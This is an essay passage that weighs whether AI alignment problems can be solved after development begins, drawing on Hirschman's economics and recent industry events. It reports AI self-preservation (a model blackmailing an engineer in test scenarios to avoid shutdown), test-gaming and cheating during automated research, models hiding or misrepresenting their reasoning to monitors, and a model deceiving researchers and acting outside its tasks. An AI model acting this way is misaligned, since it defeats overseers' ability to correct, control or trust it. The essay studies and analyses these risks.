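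Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar object to the goal itself. Their bill would ban superintelligence, pause work on advanced AI and send violators to prison for up to 20 years, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

Hirschman's argument can't answer these critics, because he assumes that a finished project is better than none. A failed dam at worst wastes the money and ruins the valley. In the rough calculation of what two years' head start would have to be worth, the critics would count the benefit as negative. On their view, the ingenuity that rescues the program makes the result worse, and everyone is better off if the true cost scares the planner away.

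## Can an AI program's safety problems be left until after it has begun?

AI companies are building systems they don't yet know how to control, and they expect to work out how as they go. The problem is called *alignment*, which means getting an AI to do what its developers intend, even when it is too capable for them to check its work. The companies are relying on the second half of Hirschman's argument, that people committed to a project will find a solution when they need one. This isn't quite the Hiding Hand, because the companies know about the difficulty.

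### What a rescue needs

Hirschman thought that several of his projects fitted Nietzsche's maxim, "That which does not destroy me, makes me stronger." He also compared his liking for once-troubled projects to Christianity's preference for the repentant sinner. Both comparisons apply only to those who survive their troubles.

The difficulty has to be survivable, people have to notice it in time, and those already committed to the project have to be able to solve it. At the Karnaphuli mill, the managers could import pulp while they looked for something better. The death of a bamboo forest was easy to notice, and they had access to other plants.

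Many AI problems also meet these conditions. If a chatbot gives rude answers, its users complain and the developers retrain it. Safety researchers worry more about an AI that pursues aims of its own, hides them from its testers, and eventually becomes impossible to switch off. The developers might not notice until they could no longer do anything about it.

The break-even rule for ordinary projects offers little reassurance here, because no later project can make up for a failure that nobody can recover from. Suppose a developer releases 20 models in turn, each with a 95 percent chance of being safe. The chance that all 20 are safe is only about 36 percent. If one failure would be permanent, a high success rate may not justify starting without knowing the difficulties. Developers can improve these odds by learning from each release, but only if they learn about the fault that matters. A pilot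 won't reveal the danger if the model behaves well only because it recognises a test.

### Why commitment can make stopping harder

Hirschman wanted people to be "caught" before trouble appeared, because they would then try harder to solve it. An invented example shows why he was right and why this is also a problem.

A company expects to spend $10 billion on a model and earn $12 billion from it. After it has spent $9 billion, its testers find a dangerous fault. Finishing the model would cost another $1 billion, so the company still stands to gain $11 billion. If it can't sell the model with the fault, it will pay up to $11 billion for a repair. Before starting, it would have paid at most $2 billion, its expected profit.

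But the company would also lose that $11 billion by giving up. If it can still sell the model and the harm would fall mostly on others, it has a strong reason to persuade itself that the fault is minor.

The paper mill couldn't make paper without raw material, so its managers had to look for some. An AI company can often sell a model whose alignment is doubtful. Commitment to the program will therefore make the company search seriously for a solution only if the law, its customers or its own rules stop it from going ahead without one.

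### Four years to solve alignment

The best-known attempt to solve alignment by a deadline began in July 2023, when OpenAI set itself the goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). It set up a team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, and promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

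In the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said his team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then have it work out how to align a smarter AI. He put the deadline at mid-2027. To check whether they could trust the first automated researcher, the team would search automatically for bad behaviour and for its causes inside the model. The team would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

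OpenAI acknowledged the difficulty, writing that it had no solution, that its existing methods would not work on superintelligence, and that success was not guaranteed. It also set a high standard for solving the problem, which included convincing other researchers that it was solved.

OpenAI's promise of computing power was less generous than it sounds, because it was a share of what the company had in 2023. If the company's computing power doubled every year, the promised amount would be little more than 1 percent of the total by the deadline.

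The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team, moving the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote when he left that safety had come second to products. Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported that the team never received the promised 20 percent.

By then the team had published some useful research, including experiments in which a weak model supervised the training of a stronger one. Nobody can tell from ten months' work whether four years with the promised computers would have been enough.

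The difficulties OpenAI announced were scientific, but competition for computers inside the company seems to have hurt the superintelligence alignment team most. OpenAI could keep releasing products without solving alignment, so most of the company could carry on without the team. Hirschman's mechanism requires people to be committed, and OpenAI's staff certainly were, but many of them were committed to goals other than the team's.

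The team's central idea survived. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described experiments in which Claude did alignment research by itself. It worked on ten kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. For each, it read the literature, proposed a way to train a smaller model, tested the result and tried again. Its methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap between the smaller model's original score and a perfect one.

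For deception, Claude closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while six experienced human researchers averaged 20 percent. The comparison overstates Claude's advantage, because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run.

In another experiment, closer to what Superalignment had planned, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours trying to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. It closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

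These results are impressive, but they are on problems that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) say they chose these problems partly for that reason. Automated research is more dangerous where people have to judge the work themselves, because they may miss errors. Aligning a superintelligence would involve a lot of such work.

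Claude also attempted to cheat in 2.4 percent of the research transcripts. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. Anthropic warns that this might not be true of future models.

### The case for solving problems along the way

A developer that releases gradually more capable models can find faults while the models are still too weak to do great damage. The best example is probably Anthropic's work on blackmail. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. That had been enough for a chatbot, but not for a model that acts on its own using software tools.

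The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1 percent.

They got the same improvement from a set of examples one twenty-eighth the size that didn't resemble the test at all. In each example, a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The model trained on these examples also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour, so it had apparently learned more than how to pass one test.

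Other experiments used documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, along with stories about AIs behaving well. Training on this material reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although many of the stories were about situations no more dramatic than a difficult conversation. In further tests, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later training by trial and error.

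Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical final alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended character they had been trained on beforehand. Developers may therefore be able to influence how a model behaves in situations they did not anticipate.

The blackmail case is close to what Hirschman had in mind. The fault appeared after Anthropic had committed to the technology, and its researchers learned things from fixing it that they could use on later models. The fault would also have been hard to study without a model capable enough to have it.

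But Kutasov and colleagues write that models weren't yet capable enough for such failures to be catastrophic, and that aligning superintelligent models is still unsolved. Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, co-wrote the paper.

### No second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this kind of learning will stop working when people need it most. Developers can practise only on AIs that are too weak to kill everyone. Their methods then have to work the first time on an AI that is strong enough to do so, because nobody will be left to learn from a failure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs.

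The argument depends on how much the first dangerous AI differs from the last safe one. If each model is only slightly more capable than the one before, developers should learn a lot about each one by testing its predecessor. But a small gain in ability can be enough to let a model escape its developers' control, and the first model able to do so would be in a situation no earlier model had faced. If it had behaved well only because it expected to be caught, its good record would be no evidence that it would keep behaving well once it could escape.

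So it matters a great deal whether good behaviour carries over to new situations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less encouraging about this than Kutasov and colleagues were seven months earlier. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

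The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found a case in which training carried over badly. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than later models. Researchers learned by testing that some methods carry over better than others, but they can't safely run the test that Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about.

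Trouble is also becoming harder to notice in time. Developers often catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. If these work well enough, developers could still notice problems that don't appear in a model's written reasoning.

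Not all researchers who take the danger seriously think failure is likely. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. In *Returning to ARC*, an alignment researcher guesses there is a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

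If the chance of an irrecoverable failure were one in four, there would be three successes for every failure. Starting without knowing the difficulties would then do more good than harm on average only if each success gained more than a third of what a failure would lose. That condition is hard to meet when a failure could mean losing everything. But existing methods could break down without causing a catastrophe, since developers might notice and stop, or find better methods.

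Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic looks very good to someone who thinks the problems are hard but solvable with its approach. If the problems are much harder than that, Mowshowitz thinks the outlook is grim for everyone.

### Do developers stop when they find trouble?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

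This is good evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a model it had planned to sell. But OpenAI had other models to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. By mid-November it had also released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with Anthropic's best public model for the highest score on an index of AI capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). So OpenAI gave up one release and kept the program going. The decision also depended on testers catching the deception, so it isn't evidence about what happens when a model deceives them successfully.

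*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes a larger problem, based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. In November, they told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

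These accounts are anonymous and don't show what share of the staff agrees, but they do show that people close to the work have noticed serious difficulties. Neither company has stopped training as a result, and several employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the start of a recent model's training to improve security.

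Some employees suggest keeping the strongest models inside the companies. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it wouldn't help much against a model that its own developers can't control. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models have already caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and Mills reports that chief executive Sam Altman publicly praised the proposal. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman then called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The companies could raise a limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman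 said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

An agreement like this could solve part of the problem with commitment, because the companies would decide when to stop before they had spent the money. Each company would also lose less by stopping, since its rivals would have to stop too. But the agreement is only a proposal so far. It suggests that OpenAI's leaders think limits may be necessary, but doesn't show that they would obey one when doing so became expensive.

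The companies would also have to agree on how to measure capability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also thought using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. That could make safety worse. Mills reports that more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting round safeguards.

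### What waiting costs

Delay can do harm too. Hirschman called a missed opportunity a "less visible, but nonetheless real, disaster". If AI can speed up medicine as it has mathematics, delaying it will mean that some people die waiting for treatments it could have found earlier. Waiting may not make AI much safer either. Anthropic could study the blackmail problem because it had built a model capable of blackmail, and companies have AI systems that do safety research only because they kept making more capable models.

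Suppose a safe superintelligence would be worth 100, an unsafe one would be worth nothing, and a company has an 80 percent chance of building a safe one today. Going ahead is worth 80 on average. At a discount rate of 5 percent, waiting a year is better only if it raises the chance of success above 84 percent. If an unsafe superintelligence would be worse than nothing, a smaller improvement would justify waiting.

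A year of serious safety research might well achieve that, but a year of simply waiting probably wouldn't. If the company waited while a rival with only a 60 percent chance went ahead, the world would be worse off than if the company had gone first. A binding limit on both companies would avoid this, provided each could check that the other was keeping to it.
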